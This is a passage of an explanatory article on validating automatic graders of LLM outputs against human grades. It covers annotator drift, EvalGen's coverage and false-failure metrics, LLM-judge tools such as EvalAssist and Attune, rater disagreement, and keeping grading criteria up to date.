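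Seven changes are too few to rule out a moderate drift, since even a split of six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight. The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. This annotator also called 10.0% of one set of new items annoying, up from 5.6% in a batch labelled on an earlier day, and the rate was steady within each batch. The annotator's standard may have changed between the two days, but there were too few hidden repeats to confirm it.

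Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a repeated item with many more people in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one written by a person, then to do the same again a median of 23 days later. The AI-generated ideas could differ the second time, but the human-written idea was the same, and participants weren't told it would be repeated.

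The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were much less stable than the average. One person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. The study is therefore better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards drift in one direction.

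Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much qualities such as originality and clarity contributed to the overall ratings, and found no significant change between the two rounds. This suggests that people can be unsure what score to give while still caring about the same qualities. But the researchers estimated these contributions for the group as a whole, so if originality came to matter more to one person and less to another, the changes could have cancelled out.

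The repeated idea also let the researchers check an apparent improvement. After the first round, they adjusted an LLM evaluator to match people's ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first round's, but the score of the unchanged human idea had risen by more. Correcting for this brought the estimated gain to −0.16 points (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45), so the team could no longer claim an improvement, though a modest one remained possible. A developer who compares this month's grades with last month's could make the same check by mixing a few old outputs in with the new ones.

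Some ratings may not reflect any standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of chatbot replies collected for research on training models from human feedback. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave both 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model.

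Ghafouri and colleagues call the ratings of the greeting "non-attitudes" because the person probably had no real opinion about it. They call the ratings of the other reply a "constructed preference", which the person formed on the spot from whatever seemed important, so the reply could look balanced one day and evasive the next.

Grading may help people form a standard, or it may only produce temporary views. The telephone company's manager might form one view about small promises on Monday and a different one on Thursday, and keep neither. A settled standard should produce similar grades on a later day and when someone words the question differently.

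Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common either is among ratings in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also categorized cases partly by subject matter, so their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes is nearly true by definition.

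People can also notice the same features each time but classify them differently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. If graders of LLM outputs behave similarly, asking them to highlight what they object to may give more stable results than asking only for a thumbs up or down. One reader of three myths is very little evidence for this, but it would be easy to test.

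There is some evidence that a group can settle on criteria. Four of the researchers behind *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a tool for improving the design of behavioural experiments, graded critiques of experiments over four rounds, discussing disagreements and revising their written instructions. Agreement was still low after the second round. Between the third and fourth, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.77 for one kind of critique and from 0.71 to 0.85 for another.

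The four graders probably had more in common than a technician and a manager who want different things from a call summary. After the fourth round, they divided the remaining critiques among themselves with no overlap, so the study doesn't show whether their agreement lasted.

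## Testing automatic graders against human grades

A telephone company that produces 10,000 call summaries a day can't have people read them all, so it needs automatic checks, called assertions, to grade most of them. It also needs to know whether those grades match the ones its staff would give. Without ground truth, developers usually test this by having a person grade a sample of outputs and measuring how often the assertions give the same grade.

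Shankar and colleagues designed EvalGen to check automatic graders against a developer's own grades while the developer is still working out the criteria. They watched nine practitioners use it and tested its algorithm on 184 outputs that two of the researchers had graded by hand.

### How EvalGen picks assertions

Once the user has edited the suggested criteria, GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion, because any one may check for the wrong thing or contain faulty code. EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs as soon as GPT-4 writes it, and discards any that crash.

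EvalGen uses the results to help decide which outputs the user should grade. It records each assertion's pass rate, then scores every output by adding up the pass rates of the assertions it failed. (The formula printed in the paper adds up the assertions an output passed, but the explanation beside it only makes sense for failures.) Failing an assertion that nearly every output passes adds more to the score because it is a stronger sign that something is wrong. For example, if 95% of call summaries pass one assertion and 10% pass another, a summary that fails only the first scores 0.95, and one that fails only the second scores 0.1.

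EvalGen alternates between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs when choosing what the user grades, so that the user sees both good and bad ones. In a comparison with 16 grades per task, choosing outputs at random gave results that varied a lot over ten trials. Methods that used the scores did better, although alternating wasn't always the best of them.

When the user stops grading, EvalGen keeps, for each criterion, the candidate grader that best matches the user's grades, provided it doesn't fail too many good outputs.

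### Coverage, false failures and alignment

EvalGen measures the match between a set of assertions and a person's grades with two figures:

coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one assertion / all bad outputs

false failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that fail at least one assertion / all good outputs

Since a single failure is enough to reject an output, adding an assertion can raise the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs rejected, but can't lower either. If each assertion wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, independently of the others, four assertions will reject 19% of good outputs and nine will reject 37%. A long list of assertions can therefore grade outputs poorly even when each assertion is reasonable on its own.

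The alignment score combines the two figures:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − the false failure rate (FFR), so it is low if either term is low. An assertion that rejects everything has a coverage of 1 and an FFR of 1, so its alignment is 0, and one that accepts everything also scores 0. An ordinary average would give both useless assertions 0.5. In the main text, Shankar and colleagues describe alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and FFR itself, which would reward false failures, but the formula in their appendix and their reported scores use 1 − FFR.

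### EvalGen against a fully automatic system

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria and assertions without human input on what matters. SPADE then searches for the smallest set of assertions that covers its criteria and stays under a limit on false failures.

In one task, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted medical facts from 84 records of doctor–patient conversations. In the other, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and reviews. The table's counts of outputs caught and wrongly failed are calculated from the reported rates.

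| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Bad outputs caught | 9 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 36 of 49 | 24 of 49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | about 6 of 57 | about 6 of 57 | 20 of 51 | 20 of 51 |
| Alignment | 48.29% | 48.29% | 66.46% | 54.35% |

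On the product task, EvalGen caught 12 more bad descriptions than SPADE with fewer than half as many assertions. This was partly because SPADE checked for negative remarks with code that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used an LLM judge to check that the whole description was positive. SPADE also tested qualities nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical summaries.

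The comparison doesn't show how much asking a person for criteria helps, because the two systems also select assertions differently. SPADE had the advantage of using every grade, while EvalGen used 16 per task. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and they probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted than a new user would.

Neither system was good enough to replace a human reader. On the medical task, 32% of all outputs were bad, and about 26% of those that passed EvalGen's assertions were still bad. On the product task, the assertions reduced the share of bad outputs from 49% to 30%, but they also rejected 20 good descriptions. SPADE found a workable set of assertions for that task only with a 40% limit on false failures instead of 10%.

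### What sixteen grades can show

The researchers could calculate these figures because they had graded every output. An ordinary user sees only a report card based on the few outputs they have graded. If eight of 16 graded outputs are bad and the assertions catch six of them, the report card will show 75% coverage, but the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 35% to 97%. If the assertions caught 75 of 100 bad outputs, the interval would run from 65% to 83%, but a user would have to grade about 310 outputs on the medical task to find 100 bad ones.

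The report card is also likely to be too favourable, because EvalGen uses the same grades to choose the assertions and to score them. Suppose GPT-4 writes five candidates for a criterion and each would catch half of all bad outputs. If their errors are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will catch six or more of the eight bad outputs the user has graded. EvalGen will select that candidate, and the user will see a coverage of at least 75%. Setting aside some grades for a final check would remove this bias, but a user with only 16 grades has few to spare.

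Showing the user suspicious outputs creates another bias. Suppose the telephone company's assertions fail 40 of 200 summaries, of which 30 are bad, and pass 160, of which 20 are bad. The assertions catch 30 of the 50 bad summaries, so the true coverage is 60%. If the manager grades eight summaries from each group and finds six bad ones among the failures and one among the passes, the coverage appears to be six out of seven, or 86%. The false failure rate appears to be two out of nine good summaries, or 22%, when it is actually 10 out of 150, or 7%.

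The manager can correct both figures by weighting the grades. Each graded failure represents five summaries and each graded pass represents 20. That gives an estimated 6 × 5 = 30 bad summaries caught and 1 × 20 = 20 missed, for the correct coverage of 60%. The corrected estimate is still very uncertain because the one missed summary counts as 20.

### Why people trusted code more than LLM judges

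The practitioners who used EvalGen preferred code assertions for counting words, checking formats and finding particular phrases, and LLM judges for vaguer criteria. One also preferred judges for some other checks, because a judge is less likely to fail an output just because its format is unexpected.

But five of the nine found LLM judges harder to trust, mainly because they couldn't edit them as easily. All nine could program, so they could read a short function and see what it would reject. One said they would read about ten lines of code but would check a longer function by its results. Developers can check a judge only by its results, since reading the grading prompt doesn't show how the model will apply it. Some also doubted that a judge would keep working on real users' inputs, and one asked, "do I have to rerun this entire process?"

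Participants' trust in a grader didn't track how many mistakes they could see. They found the code more obviously out of line with what they wanted. For example, it searched for the "#" character and ignored a company's name taken from a hashtag. But such a mistake is easy to find and stays fixed once someone corrects it. A judge's mistakes may be rarer and still cause more worry, because nobody knows which outputs they will affect.

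Eight of the nine participants checked the assertions by looking down each one's column of results for outputs it had failed. This finds false failures quickly, but it can't reveal a bad output that every assertion passed. Only one participant read across the rows, output by output, to look for missed faults.

### Instructing a judge with EvalAssist

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied how people write and revise instructions for LLM judges. Fifteen practitioners at IBM used a tool that supports two methods. In direct assessment, the judge grades each output on a scale the user defines, such as "Yes" and "No". In pairwise comparison, the judge compares outputs two at a time and picks the better one, and the tool ranks them by how often they win.

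Each participant judged article summaries, the inclusiveness of emails about an office party, and the faithfulness of a chatbot's answers to company documents. They did each task with both methods and stopped when they were satisfied with their criteria. The automatic judges were open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.

The 15 participants ran 131 evaluations, about one and a half per task. They ran about 0.7 more per task with direct assessment than with pairwise comparison, and found its explanations more helpful, though the tool also made those explanations easier to see. Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison and the others said it depended on the task. Those who preferred comparison found it easier for qualities that are hard to define, such as what makes a summary good. One who preferred direct assessment pointed out that a ranking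 always has a winner, even if every output is bad. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from six for four outputs to 4,950 for 100.

The most common revision in direct assessment, at 37% of changes, was to make a criterion more specific. Participants often made criteria too specific because they were looking at several summaries of a single article. One participant's criterion required a description of Vivien Leigh's dress, including its price and the date, so it would be useless for the next article. Other participants left the criterion so vague that its meaning was open to the judge's interpretation.

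Participants also disagreed about what made an email inclusive. Some thought it should mention every holiday, and others thought it should mention none. One thought it meant the gift exchange should cost no more than $40. A judge could follow any of these instructions perfectly and still give grades that conflict with what the rest of the company wants.

Agreement with the judge could rise when participants rewrote the criteria or switched to a different model. Some participants also changed their expected answer after reading the judge's explanation. Such a change can correct a mistake, and one participant wrote, "The AI judge was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric." But people can also abandon a correct answer because the explanation is persuasive, and agreement rises either way. A team could separate the two cases by recording a person's grade before showing them the judge's,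 and having a colleague who has seen neither grade settle the disagreements.

EvalAssist also ran every judgement twice, with the options in a different order. In 35% of evaluations, at least one result changed with the order. The rate for individual judgements was probably lower, because each evaluation covered several outputs. For example, if an evaluation covered four outputs and each result had a 10% chance of changing, about 34% of evaluations would include a change. Some participants simplified their criteria when warned about these changes, but the study doesn't show whether this made the judge more consistent.

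### Correcting a judge's scores with Attune

People who give an automatic grader written instructions often can't predict how an edit will affect its scores. One practitioner observed by Chopra and colleagues complained, "Same prompt, same everything, but now I have a different distribution, why?!" The researchers then built Attune, which lets users correct scores directly.

One of their examples concerns two children in a simulated disaster, scored from 1 to 4 for severity. One has no pulse and isn't breathing. The other is breathing fast and bleeding from the ears but makes eye contact. GPT-4.1 gave both a 4, but clinicians gave the second child a 2.

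Attune shows the model two patients at a time and asks which should score higher and why. It then computes the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons and turns the model's reasons into a list of criteria and rules. If a user drags a patient from 1 to 3, Attune keeps that patient at 3 and recalculates the other scores to fit. Users can also edit the rules or describe a change in a chat, and Attune shows its plan before carrying it out.

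Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with prompts improved by an automatic optimiser, giving both the same information. The table shows how often each gave exactly the same score as the human experts.

| Task | Initial instructions: prompt / Attune | With examples | With the correct spread of scores | With written scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 86 patients (1–4) | 36% / 60% | 46% / 63% | 44% / 58% | 78% / 86% |
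| Persuasiveness of 500 essays (1–6) | 12% / 18% | 31% / 43% | 46% / 61% | 41% / 58% |
| Relevance of 500 products (0–2) | 54% / 56% | 54% / 57% | 52% / 64% | 56% / 62% |

Attune did better than the prompt in every comparison. In the last column, however, the researchers translated the written rules into Attune's criteria by hand and did no similar work for the prompt. For the patients, the written rules raised the prompt's accuracy by 42 points, more than Attune's largest advantage over the prompt on any task, which was 24 points. A team that can write down its grading standard should probably do so before buying or building a better judge.

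Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control 4 out of 5. An emergency surgeon added age as a criterion after noticing that the rules didn't account for how much more serious blood loss is in a child. The study had no comparison tool, so the ratings don't show that Attune gave the experts more control than a prompt would have.

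Some of the experts' confidence rested on weak evidence. Each graded between three and eight records to track Attune's accuracy, and the surgeon found grading even four or five patients helpful. But if Attune matches all five of a person's grades, its true accuracy could still be as low as 48%. Some experts added a criterion, found that it applied to no records, and took this as a sign that the list of criteria was complete. This shows only that the added criterion was unnecessary, and another one could still be missing. Chopra and colleagues warn that the criteria come from the model's stated reasons, which may not be what determined its choices.

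### When competent graders disagree

Teams usually combine several people's grades into one label and count how often the automatic grader matches it. This works if people disagree only because someone made a mistake. But if two different grades are both reasonable, this method counts one of them as an error.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing people to choose one answer loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose ten people at the telephone company judge whether each of two summaries is complete. For the first summary, seven are sure it is complete and three are sure it isn't. For the second, four are sure it is complete and six think either answer is reasonable. If those six split evenly when forced to choose, both summaries get seven votes for "yes" and three for "no".

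| | Forced to choose "yes" | Would accept "yes" | Would accept "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Second summary | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A judge that answers "no" to both gets the same mark for each answer, even though seven people would object to the first and only four to the second.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking graders to select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable. A team can then compare the judge's answers with the share of people who would accept each one. In simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per item with a "maybe" option worked about as well as three without it, so adding the option improves the choice without requiring more ratings.

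They also used people's ratings of the toxicity of online comments to test how the choice of measure affects which of five judges a team would pick. The dataset contained only forced choices, so they had to assume what share of the people who hadn't called a comment toxic would have accepted that label. When they assumed 30%, a team using the conventional measure would have picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the same decision as the human raters on 55% of comments. The best judge, Mistral Small, did so on 84%.

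That result depends heavily on the assumed share. If the share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the five. If it was zero, Mistral Small agreed with people on only 6% of comments, yet it still came out best on one of the alternative measures. If it was 40%, Mistral Small agreed with people on every comment. This is the pattern one would expect from a judge that calls nearly every comment toxic. The case study is therefore a good reason to ask people which answers they would accept, rather than change the measure and guess the share.

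Disagreement among human graders can also make an automatic judge look better than a person. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three sets of software ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that can handle more than two graders and accounts for how far apart their scores are. In one set, six people rated how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. GPT-4's agreement with the median of their ratings was 0.75, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.69.

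A median of six ratings varies less than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five people's ratings, the people scored 0.78 and GPT-4 no longer scored higher than they did.

Looking only at disputed items produces a similar illusion, because selecting them guarantees low agreement between the human raters. In a study of summaries of computer code, He and colleagues treated one human rater as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater appeared to beat the other two by a wider margin than GPT-4-turbo did.

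The team cannot use these methods to settle whether call summaries should suit the technician or the manager, but it can report the judge's agreement with each separately.

### How well judges agree with people in 2026

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which were not consistently better than the older judges. On the explanations in the commit messages, the three models scored between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.78 for a person. On whether summaries of Java code covered the right content, they scored between 0.49 and 0.59, compared with 0.84 for a person. On the readability of code, they scored below 0.20, compared with 0.40 for a person.

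This doesn't mean that judges have stopped improving. The researchers reused prompts written for the older models, and each older judge was the one that had done best on that dataset. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were also already available. The readability ratings came from nine students who agreed poorly with each other, so a model that differs from them isn't necessarily a worse judge of code. But a team that wants a judge to reproduce its own people's grades evidently needs to do more than choose a stronger model.

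Other studies from 2026 found closer agreement, especially on narrower questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* had GPT-5.6 Sol check how completely answers recalled a set of facts. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge decided whether a reply broke a particular rule. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge classified how a model treated a claim after a user disagreed.

| Study | Judge and person (kappa) | Two people (kappa) |
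|---|---|---|
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | 0.82 to 0.88 | – |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.52 | 0.54 |

In the last of these, the judge matched the two people's agreed label in only 45% of cases when there were four categories, but in 85% when there were two (keep or drop the claim). A team that needs only a pass or fail may therefore get a more reliable judge by not asking for finer grades.

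Agreement can also differ between criteria within a study. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used automatic judges to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Their kappa with people was 0.86 for accuracy on a task and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but 0.48 for whether a plan to test the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans. A single average would have hidden that the plans most needed a human grader.

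Some favourable comparisons have the flaw that He and colleagues describe. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three automatic judges and three people rated the stance of 200 replies. The judges' median score correlated at 0.85 with the people's median, while pairs of people correlated at 0.77. The judges are clearly useful for this task, but the figures don't show that they are better than a person, because medians vary less than individual ratings.

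High raw agreement can also be misleading, especially for rare faults. Suppose a person finds personal data in five of 100 call summaries and a judge also flags five, but only one summary is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, yet the judge has missed four of the five summaries the person found. Kappa is only 0.16, because two graders who each flagged 5% at random would agree about 90% of the time. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports low kappas alongside high agreement for this reason, and its researchers kept the judge after also looking at the kinds of disagreement. For personal data, the telephone company should look first at coverage, the share of the summaries found by the person that the judge also flags, which is 20% here.

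### Grades that go out of date

A judge that matches a person's grades well may be matching a standard the person no longer holds. Suppose the telephone company's manager grades 100 summaries in January, requiring each to report every promise, and the team adjusts a judge until it matches 95 of the grades. By March, the manager requires only promises that affect the outcome of the call, which would reverse 12 of the grades. A new judge that applied the March standard perfectly would match only 88 of the January grades, so a team that compared the two judges on those grades would keep the outdated one.

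Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a way to keep track of such changes. Their five cards contain 45 questions about a judge's purpose, criteria, development, final set-up and evaluation. The questions include whether the criteria changed while the team was adjusting the judge, how the team decided to stop, and how it plans to maintain the judge if conditions change. The researchers also recommend a small pilot that includes randomly chosen and difficult cases.

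The cards come from a review of earlier research, and no one has tested whether teams that fill them in get better judges. Answering 45 questions is also a lot of work for a developer who edits a prompt several times a day. But writing a dated note of each criterion and the grades made under it would take little time, and the telephone company could use it to see which grades to revisit. If the manager had also written down why each summary was bad, the team could find the 12 affected summaries without regrading all 100.

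Old grades can also remain in the judge's prompt. Some EvalGen users wanted to add their graded outputs to it as few-shot examples. This would probably help the judge match their grades, but rewording a criterion would then not be enough to update the judge. A summary the manager marked bad in January for leaving out an emailed link would still be in the prompt as an example of a bad summary.
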